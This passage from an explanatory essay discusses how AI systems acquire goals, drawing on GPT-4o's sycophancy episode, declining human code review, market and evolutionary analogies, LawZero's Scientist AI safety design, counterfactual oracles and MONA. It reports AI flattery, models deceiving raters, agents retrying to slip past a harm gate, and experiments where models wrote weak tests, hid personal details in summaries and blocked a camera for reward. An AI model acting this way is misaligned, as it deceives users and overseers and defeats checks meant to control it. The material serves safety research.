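The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once w exceeds one third. If, for example, w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.1, the frank answer still leads 7.1 to 6.9 after either change alone. After both changes, the flattering answer leads 7.2 to 6.8.

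Users then influenced the decision to release the model. The small number who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

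In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user tests looked good. The episode supports both sides of the dispute over deliberate choice, because selection produced a trait that OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged, but OpenAI removed it within days of recognizing it. The trait was easy to notice, however, because the model displayed it in conversations with the public.

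A model can please people without pursuing a goal. If users had begun to dislike flattery, the released GPT-4o would presumably have kept flattering them until OpenAI retrained it. By the causal test, OpenAI's process of training, testing and release was the agent pursuing approval, and the model may only have acquired a habit of flattery.

Rewarding single replies favours different behaviour from rewarding completed tasks. A model with a fixed habit of agreeing can earn a thumbs-up when the user is judging one reply. Booking a trip takes many steps, and a fixed habit will fail at the first unexpected web page, so rewarding completed bookings favours models that notice what went wrong and try something else. The two pressures can conflict when a user's program is broken, because flattery means praising the program but passing tests requires repairing it. They combine when a customer's approval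 is the only evidence that a task is finished, because an agent that convinces her it has booked the trip then scores as well as one that has booked it.

### How much people still check

Gwern predicted that competition would eliminate human approval of AI's decisions, because people account for a growing share of the delay as software gets faster. Programming is a good place to test this prediction, because AI already writes much of the code and companies record who reviewed it.

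*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. It measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that the company accepts into its code. By April 2026 each active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Its main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, and that wider trends at the company account for the rest of the increase.

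The total number of proposed changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Combining the figures gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to handle:

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
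| With written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People were reviewing and commenting on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed had grown ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that the missing human reviews had rarely caught serious errors, or that the automated reviews caught them instead. It may also be too early to tell, since He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than other changes to go from the first human review to acceptance. Late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically, which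 is how Gwern would expect a company to respond to such a delay.

This company had unusually favourable conditions, including no limit on spending for AI tools. Bodkin and colleagues found a smaller change in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024, and a slightly smaller share of those that did, but reviewers wrote about half as many comments per line of code. For accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from about 50 per cent to below 30.

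How much people are involved in Google's coding depends on what counts as involvement. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI wrote 25 per cent of the company's new code in October 2024 and 75 per cent in 2026, and engineers then reviewed it. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI can therefore write most of the code while people remain involved in most of the changes. But an engineer who steers an agent halfway through a job may never read the finished code.

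The report also found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own AI progress. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His account is compatible with the 88 per cent figure, since AI can speed up research that people still direct.

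The prediction that competition will remove human approval has therefore come true only in part. Routine checking is declining, and at the company He and colleagues studied it declined quickly once AI produced more than people could read. But people still direct most of the work. Stein also cites a survey from outside the big AI companies in which 68 per cent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. These figures also don't show that competition caused the decline in checking. The company He and colleagues studied was pursuing its own management's target, and nobody compared it with rivals that had kept full human review. Such a comparison would be a better test of Gwern's claim, especially if it covered a period long enough for hidden defects to appear.

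Companies could reward understanding as well as output. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent experts without help from AI. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work. Auditors could check a random sample of projects. If the people responsible didn't understand their work in a quarter of the projects, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). No AI company has tried this yet. One that did might weaken the audits to keep up with its rivals, so Bodkin and colleagues think an outside rule binding all AI companies would be the strongest protection.

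## Markets, organizations and evolution as precedents

The shift toward AI tools that act came from many separate downloads, and nobody planned it. Markets, organizations and natural selection were producing unplanned results long before AI. Their history is evidence about whether a system can pursue a goal that its parts lack.

### Traders who bid at random

In a double auction, buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and a sale happens whenever a bid and an asking price meet. Many stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published the results of such auctions among volunteers, each of whom knew only what the goods were worth to them. Prices soon settled near the level at which supply equals demand, although none of them could have calculated it.

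In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people with programs to test how much this depended on the traders' intelligence. They used 12 programs, six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a private cost. The programs had no memory and offered random prices up to 200. When a bid met an ask, the sale took place at the earlier of the two prices, and the auction cancelled all other offers.

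In one version the programs could name any price. In the other, a budget rule barred buyers from bidding more than a unit was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost them.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the total profit of all traders as a share of the most they could have made. If a buyer who values a unit at 120 gets it from a seller whose cost is 60, the sale creates a gain of 60. The price only determines how they divide it. If a buyer who values the unit at 40 gets it from a seller whose cost is 90, the sale destroys 50. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the averages:

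| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random programs, any price | 78.3% |
| Random programs with the budget rule | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Under the budget rule, no sale can destroy value, so the market falls short only when a worthwhile sale never happens or the wrong trader gets the unit. Repetition prevents most missed sales. In the first example above, a random bid between 0 and 120 meets a random ask between 60 and 200 only about 11 per cent of the time, but if both traders name new prices 20 times, the chance of at least one match is about 90 per cent. Buyers with high values also draw their bids from a wider range, so they tend to bid higher and buy first.

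Programs that trade at random even reproduce some behaviour that economists had attributed to strategy. People trade at lower prices when an auction has a price ceiling above the equilibrium price, although in theory such a ceiling shouldn't matter. The programs do too, because the ceiling cuts off the highest offers. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that the programs showed five of seven known effects of such price controls.

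### What the critics found

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the budget rule describes the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off, rather than the market. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but he can't stop her from overpaying, because he doesn't know what the goods are worth to her. They also deny that prices settle when traders bid at random. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that learned from past bids which offers were likely to succeed, so a little learning was enough to make prices nearly as stable as they were with people.

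Another of the auction's rules, which cancels all outstanding offers after each sale, mattered more than had been recognised. *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) reports 500 simulations with 200 random traders, in which average efficiency was 91.0 per cent with the rule and 49.7 per cent without it. Cancelling an offer gives its owner another chance to name a price, whereas each trader got only one chance when offers were kept.

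Prices depend on the setting too. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, show that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, writes that some market outcomes are robust to differences in traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to them. Efficiency seems fairly robust under suitable rules, but price stability does not.

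As Gjerstad and Shachat correctly argue, the traders contribute something, but only a little. Each program just refuses to trade at a loss, and none tries to increase the total gain. Combined with those refusals, the rules for matching offers and trying again bring the total gain close to its maximum.

That doesn't make the auction an agent. If a fault in the delivery system sent every unit to the buyer who valued it least, the random traders would go on bidding exactly as before while the gains collapsed, so the auction fails the causal test. Human traders would notice and change their bids, but the adaptation would come from agents who were already there. It could also come from the auction's designers. LiCalzi and his co-authors compare trading rules to find ones that perform better, so the auction and its designers together could pass the test, as a thermostat and its designers do.

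### When a group's view differs from its members' views

An organization's members are agents, but the organization can still end up with a position that most of them reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use a voting problem to explain how this happens. Suppose three trustees of a village hall consider two claims: that the roof needs replacing (p) and that the hall can afford a new one (q).

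| Trustee | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can allow every combination of consistent opinions, give all members equal weight, decide each claim by the same rule from the votes on that claim alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of views.

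The trustees therefore can't follow the majority on every claim and stay consistent. If they voted on p and q separately and accepted what follows, they would replace the roof, although two of the three reject "p and q". If they voted only on the last column, they would leave the roof alone. They could also require a majority of more than two thirds, which guarantees consistency for three claims like these, but on a board of three that means unanimity, which would settle none of the claims here. The same opinions lead to different decisions under different procedures, so we can't predict what the board will do from its members' opinions alone.

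List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* sets three conditions for an intentional agent. The agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the first in pursuit of the second. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three. A company might meet them through its accounts, its profit target and the staff who carry out its decisions.

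List argues that some groups really are agents because we can't explain their behaviour well without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as maximizing profit, and he thinks a firm may fit that model better than any human does. Pedestrians on a street are not a group agent by this standard, and neither are workers on strike, whose individual aims explain what they do. He also suggests treating group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence.

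Sceptics reply that members don't vote sincerely. Ben believes that the roof needs replacing but doesn't want the board to pay for it. If the board votes only on p and q, he can vote against p, which then fails by two votes to one, and the roof stays as it is. The board has officially adopted a view that two of its three members think is false. To explain this, we need to know what Ben wanted, and treating the board as a rational agent with beliefs of its own would only mislead us.

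This is a good reason to distrust a group's official beliefs, but it doesn't make the group's structure irrelevant. Ben lied because of the procedure, and he would have had no reason to if the board had voted on the last column. The causal test is also unaffected, because it doesn't require a group to have sincere beliefs. A firm that cuts its price when customers become more sensitive to price is responding to the effects of its actions, even if its managers reached the decision by bargaining and bluffing. Its profit target can also remain after every manager who helped set it has left.

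### How natural selection produced goals

Life is the strongest precedent, because it began with chemistry that had no goals. Some molecules happened to promote their own copying. Copying errors produced variants, and those that lasted longer or copied faster became more common. This process required variation, inheritance and differences in success, but no foresight.

Much later, the same process produced organisms that look for food. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a moment, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves toward food. Its ancestors left more descendants because they moved this way.

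In 1970 George Price published an equation that describes how selection changes a population. Let z be the amount of some trait an individual has, w the number of offspring it leaves, and δ the average difference in the trait between those offspring and their parent. A bar marks an average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Then

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × δ).

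The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures the effect of selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term, the average of w × δ, accounts for imperfect inheritance.

In a population of 100 bacteria, 50 swim toward sugar (z = 1) and 50 swim at random (z = 0). Each sugar-seeker leaves three offspring and each random swimmer leaves one, so the average number of offspring, w̄, is 2. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If offspring always resemble their parents, the second term is zero and Δz̄ is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The share of sugar-seekers therefore rises from 50 to 75 per cent, which matches a direct count of 150 out of 200. If a tenth of the sugar-seekers' offspring lose the ability, the second term is −0.15 and the share rises only to 67.5 per cent.

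Now suppose somebody poisons the sugar, so that sugar-seekers leave one offspring each and the others leave three. The covariance becomes −0.5 and the share of sugar-seekers falls to 25 per cent. No individual bacterium has adapted, and the remaining sugar-seekers still swim toward the poison. The population responded over a generation, much as retraining would change a network that can't adapt by itself. Selection also produced animals that respond within their own lifetimes, such as rats that avoid a food after it has made them ill.

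The equation is only a form of accounting. It holds for anything that leaves copies, including AI products that companies imitate because those products sell, but it can't predict which traits will help.

### How far the comparison with training holds

Training and natural selection both keep what scores well, but the result may pursue something other than the score. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals it can't use as food. Selection favoured the enjoyment of sex because it led to children, but people who enjoy sex also use contraception. A network that learned to look for red things when its developers had rewarded it for reaching doors would be a similar case.

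Evolution and training work very differently, though. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient descent calculates each change to reduce the error. Selection also shaped how brains grow and what they find rewarding, but each animal has to learn the rest for itself because the genome doesn't record what animals learn. Training directly adjusts the parameters that produce a network's outputs. Quintin Pope, a critic of the counting argument, has argued that training is therefore more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. People pursue goals other than reproductive success, but these differences make that weaker evidence about what goals a trained network will have.

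The most important difference between evolution and AI training, for self-preservation, is what gets copied. An organism has to survive long enough to reproduce, so natural selection has favoured traits that help it survive. When developers train a model to predict existing text, acting to stay in use would not improve its score. Selection for self-preservation appears only when copying depends on use, as when a company builds its next assistant from the one that customers kept. Evolution is therefore a better precedent for the market in AI products than for the training of a single predictor, although developers can withdraw a product and nobody had that control over early life.

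### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch draws on wars and economies to warn about AI. He describes processes that depend very little on which agents carry out which parts. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, writes in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer explain the important decisions better than the particular firms that fill them. Gode and Sunder's auction is a small example, because replacing one random trader with another would hardly affect its efficiency.

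Critch tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine causes it. In one, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that can run without input from outside companies. Competitive pressure to produce keeps the web growing.

One objection is that a company which faithfully serves its shareholders could also automate fully, join the same web and produce just as efficiently. It isn't clear when such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. The objection is serious when shareholders understand what their company does and would bear the harm themselves, but much weaker when the harm falls on others. Suppose a factory can cut its costs by 5 per cent by polluting a river. If one owner refuses, customers may move to a cheaper rival that pollutes instead. Replacing the owner of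 any one factory won't stop the pollution, but a rule that binds all of them could.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, also describes how humans could lose control without any AI rebelling. Levine attributes the danger to two trends. First, competition pushes people to delegate to technology they don't understand, because those who refuse fall behind. A trading program, for example, might make money for reasons its creators can't explain. Second, large institutions serve human interests partly because they consist of humans, so their goals may drift as AI agents take over the work of companies, governments and armies.

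The auction helps explain the second trend, because efficiency includes the gains of whoever is trading. Suppose a building is worth $900 a month to a family and $1,000 to an automated company that wants to fill it with computers. In an efficient market, the company gets it. If the company's profits go to people, they may be better off overall. If it spends everything on more buildings and computers, people aren't better off, but the market is equally efficient in both cases.

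People could still own the companies and vote on the laws that govern them, so losing their jobs wouldn't by itself mean losing control. But those protections might weaken too, since governments depend on their citizens partly for labour and taxes. How quickly that would happen, if at all, depends on politics, which neither the auction nor the Price equation models.

### General capability from narrower agents

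Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 that general capability might first appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills. Such a network resembles Drexler's collection of AI services, but its parts are agents that can delegate work to one another. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger versions of the human-level systems, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself. They use "superintelligence" to mean roughly a system more capable than a large human organization.

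Suppose one agent knows planning law, another designs buildings and a third negotiates with suppliers. None could get a house built alone, but a network that passes the work between them might. If the agents settled questions by majority vote, the network would face the trustees' problem, and what it did would depend partly on the procedure its designers chose to keep its positions consistent.

A more capable network doesn't necessarily have a goal of its own. If each job begins with a person's request and every agent stops when its part is finished, the goal is in the request. The goal is harder to locate if agents create jobs for one another and send more work to those that complete it, because the network could then keep going after the original request no longer mattered. In the hacking incident at Hugging Face in July 2026, a goal passed from one AI agent to hundreds of others. Since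 these were already agents, the incident doesn't show agency arising from parts that lack it.

Researchers could test whether the network itself has a goal by replacing its agents one at a time, without passing on their instructions or memories, and then changing the effects of the network's actions. If the network still adjusted its actions to reach the same outcome, the goal would have to be in the agents' connections or shared records. Removing the goal would then require changing those connections or records, because retraining any single agent would leave it in place.

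## Scientist AI and other designs meant to prevent agency

If developers could train a model that never acquired a goal, they would not have to find and remove one. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build such a model, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). LawZero's design, Scientist AI, is the most developed attempt to keep a predictor from becoming an agent.

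### Where Bengio thinks unstated goals come from

In September 2026 Bengio traced the recent misbehaviour of AI agents to the two stages of their training. A model first learns to imitate text written by people with goals, and it picks up those goals. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to get results or approval. After training ends, the model keeps behaving as if it will still be rewarded.

Approval is an especially vague target, because raters don't specify which behaviour they are rewarding and a model can win their approval by deceiving them. Bengio also expects agents to cooperate wherever their goals overlap, even if nobody intended them to. He thinks misbehaviour could get worse as models improve, since a larger model trained for longer is better at finding ways to reach its goals.

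He offers all this as hypotheses. His account of where the goals come from fits the evidence well, including GPT-4o's flattery and the malicious characters that emerged when researchers trained models on bad advice. His prediction of growing severity is less certain, because some of the most capable models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests.

### Training a predictor without goals

Bengio and 15 co-authors set out the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true.

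Before training, a program rewrites the data. It records measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, "the Earth constantly accelerates upward" becomes "the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward." A language model trained on a blackmailer's letter learns how to continue the letter, but a predictor trained on the rewritten data should learn only that somebody wrote it. LawZero hopes that the same step will protect against hostile instructions, since "ignore all previous instructions" would reach the predictor as a record that somebody wrote it.

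Most of the data then consist of reports, but users want to know what is true. For each reported claim, training adds an unobserved variable for whether the claim is true, and the predictor estimates it from all the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other unobserved facts that might explain the data, and the predictor assigns each a probability.

Suppose the predictor starts with a 30 per cent probability that a new drug works, and the manufacturer announces that it does. If the manufacturer would say so 95 per cent of the time for a drug that works and 80 per cent of the time for one that doesn't, the announcement raises the probability only to 34 per cent. An independent laboratory then reports the same result, which it would do 90 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't, and this raises the probability to 82 per cent. A model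 that imitates text might repeat the manufacturer's announcement if enough websites had copied it.

The most important requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the model's deployed outputs. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of records and choose between versions only by how well they fit those records. They may later add records of what happened after release, but only as ordinary data for a new training run. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training rewards it only for forecasting them correctly, not for causing them. The requirement rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, as well as releasing two versions of a forecaster and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that can select for a version that influences events to match its forecasts.

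Formally, this requirement is a symmetry. Consider a counter that moves up or down by one each second, where the chance of moving up is whatever the predictor forecasts, within a range of 25 to 75 per cent. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the predictor gives. A predictor that aimed to bring the counter to 10 would favour "up" below 10 and "down" above it. But nothing in the past data distinguishes up from down, so a symmetrical predictor must give "up" the same chance at 5 as it gives "down" at −5. At zero it must give each 50 per cent, so it can't steer the counter to 10.

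Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that the predictor could still steer the counter to zero, because that behaviour is symmetric. They require symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make asymmetric errors, and they concede that this symmetry is difficult to verify from a model's behaviour.

Finally, the predictor is stateless, so it keeps no memory between queries. This makes it harder to carry out a plan in stages, but the protection is limited because the surrounding software may include a history of earlier queries in the next one, much as a coding agent's scaffold does.

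### The gate between prediction and action

The scaffold decides which predictions to release. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and how likely that harm is if it withholds it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, but also a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "no prediction".

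The rule compares log-odds:

Δ = log[odds of harm if released] − log[odds of harm if withheld].

The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a limit α. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 per cent without the answer and 30 per cent with it. Releasing the answer then raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a 42-fold increase, so Δ is about 3.7.

The same gate can check actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that has a goal, makes a plan and proposes installing a software patch. It may install the patch only if the predicted harm is within preset limits. Such a system is an agent by the causal test, but its assigned goal is in the scaffold, where people can read and delete it.

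The gate works only if withholding an answer is safe. A doctor who asks whether two drugs interact dangerously may harm a patient if she gets no answer. Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 500 answers raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would rise about 148-fold, although no single answer came near a reasonable limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats the safety of the whole series as a separate assumption and suggests giving the system a total risk budget.

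Tests on existing agents are a further reason for caution. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in two environments with guardrails that forecast the consequences of actions. Relying more heavily on forecasts did not steadily improve safety, and forecasts of harm became much less reliable over longer horizons. Some of the safety gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so those gains can't have come from the forecasts' content. Scientist AI's fixed threshold should avoid the problem of agents ignoring warnings, but it still needs accurate long-range forecasts.

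### The safety bound

Training begins with random parameters and could pass through dangerous predictors on the way to an accurate one. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the gate would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit that the designers choose. Bengio and his co-authors prove that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The predictors that random initialization could produce are sorted into narrow bands, so that those in each band have about the same error on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and C limits how many times larger training can make that fraction. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, so it would not limit the chance.

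The proof is that after training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the sizes of C and R, and nobody can calculate either for a real system.

The paper argues that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In its example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

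This tiny number is correct only if the mistakes are independent, which the theorem doesn't require. Suppose that one predictor in a million wrongly rates anything that encourages emotional dependence as harmless. That single error could produce all 10,000 mistakes. R would then be at least one in a million, and with C still at 1,000, the bound would be no better than one in a thousand. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training objective.

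C raises a different problem, since rarity among random networks is usually poor evidence about what training produces. Comparing only predictors with similar error avoids part of this problem, because it excludes the general improvement in accuracy. Among equally accurate predictors, training could still be more likely to produce the dangerous ones. Consequence-invariant training removes the most obvious reason for this, but the same feature could make a network both dangerous and easy for training to find.

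Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among networks with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Even a proof would cover only the harms that an ideal reasoner could foresee from the same data. For example, an honest predictor will approve a toxic chemical if nothing in the data suggests that it is toxic.

### Inner optimizers and self-fulfilling forecasts

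Training might produce a planner with its own aims inside the predictor. Bengio and his co-authors reply that such a planner would still need a long series of coordinated false approvals, which their bound covers whatever the source of the errors. The planner would also have to reveal its reasoning through the Explainer or keep it in a form that can't be put into words. They admit that the design doesn't rule out such hidden reasoning.

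This reply is incomplete, because a planner is a single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors. Planners are also not always rare, since researchers found one in every Sokoban network they examined. LawZero's argument therefore also depends on the claim that training on a fixed dataset gives a planner no aim beyond prediction, which is plausible but unproven.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that an accuracy score can reward a forecaster for steering events, which makes self-fulfilling forecasts a problem. LawZero's answer is to have the predictor estimate, for example, how likely a bank run would be if the published forecast were 10 per cent, 20 per cent, and so on. The scaffold then looks for a fixed point, a forecast that would still be correct after publication.

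If there are several such forecasts, like the 10, 60 and 90 per cent in one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the scaffold would choose one by an explicit rule. If the rule were to pick the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, the scaffold would publish 10 per cent. The system as a whole would then be choosing a forecast based on its effects, which the design forbids the predictor to do, but people can inspect the rule and change it.

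In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest a rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of answers instead of a single one. Both methods need accurate estimates for announcements that nobody has made, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

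### Can a predictor without goals compete?

The pseudonymous critic raymond d doubts that the line between predictor and agent is as sharp as LawZero suggests, arguing that a model that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs as moves. That is true of the whole system, but LawZero aims only to keep the goal in the added code and out of the predictor's parameters.

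A more practical objection is that customers want agents, as the growing use of action tools suggests. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, says Bengio believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Bengio also argues that Scientist AI can use almost all the techniques and data that companies use now and need not cost more.

The guarantees in the published paper don't cover agents built on the predictor, deliberate misuse, or groups of predictors that interact. The design also requires developers to train the predictor from scratch, so LawZero can reuse other companies' methods but not their trained models. The paper argues that the rewritten data retain everything needed to match a language model's abilities, but it doesn't test this claim.

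The design is also incomplete. The paper specifies what the program that rewrites the data must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant reports that Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too dangerous.

This would let companies keep selling agents, which largely answers the objection about competition, but it would not change any goals those agents have. An agent that keeps retrying after the gate blocks it is in effect searching for the predictor's mistakes. If the gate wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 variations has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Operators would need to limit attempts or treat repeated refusals as a warning.

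### Other safeguards and the loops they cut

Scientist AI's training rule cuts the connection between a prediction's effects and later training. Other designs cut the loop in different places.

| Safeguard | Connection it cuts | Connection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-invariant training | From a deployed output's effects to training | People and scaffolds act on the output |
| Counterfactual oracle | From the effects of an answer people read to its score | People act on the answer |
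| Blocked training signal | From a forecast's influence to the adjustment of that forecast | Later data reflect the influence |
| MONA | From later results to the reward for an earlier step | Each step affects its own reward |
| No action tools | From the model's output directly to the world | Readers can carry out the answer |

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle, which chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. A separate mechanism occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle receives a score only for those answers. Influencing readers can't improve the score, because nobody reads the scored answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this by diagramming the connections between the answer, the world and the reward.

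This makes the oracle less accurate. In the newspaper's bank example, publishing a forecast of p makes the chance of a run 0.1 + 0.8p. If the chance is 20 per cent without a forecast, the oracle announces 20 per cent, and the chance rises to 26 per cent once depositors read it. The mismatch can be useful for warnings. Engineers who ask which dam will fail want to know what would happen without the answer, so that they can prevent the failure.

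Training is also slow. If the mechanism erases one answer in 100, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scores, and nobody gets to use those 100 answers. An operator impatient for more data could undo the safeguard by scoring the other 9,900 answers too. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids wasting answers by confining the erasures to a hypothetical world that the system uses for planning, but the result depends on how well the system models that world. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. An oracle that can only pick one of eight options transmits three bits, which is too little for a persuasive argument but also for an explanation of a new medicine.

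Developers can instead let people read every answer and block part of the training signal. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, analyses a method that adjusts a forecast to match the outcome while treating the outcome's probability as fixed. At a forecast of 0.6, the same bank has a 58 per cent chance of a run. If training takes the forecast's influence into account, the slope of the expected squared error is −0.12, so training raises the forecast and makes a run more likely. If that influence is blocked, the slope is 2 × (0.6 − 0.58) = 0.04, so training lowers the forecast toward 0.5, where it matches the chance of a run.

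If several forecasts are honest, blocking the signal means that the one the system settles on depends on where training starts, as in ordinary retraining. Treutlein and Hudson therefore think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence. The block is also easy to remove by accident. Switching to a standard reinforcement learning method restores the incentive to steer. An automated search for the best training settings can also restore it, if the search compares settings by total accuracy on events that the forecasts affect.

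MONA, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is meant for systems that do act. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step can earn credit for making a later trick possible. MONA gives each step only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future:

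ordinary training: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …
MONA: rₜ + approval of step t.

The overseer still thinks ahead, but the agent gets no reward for a long-term plan that the overseer doesn't recognize as good.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that faulty programs passed. With MONA, it kept writing useful tests, and its programs were better. In a second experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without certain personal details and then decide on the loans. It learned to secretly encode those details in the summaries with ordinary training, but not with MONA. In a simple simulated world, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera to collect extra reward, while the MONA agent did the job as its designers intended.

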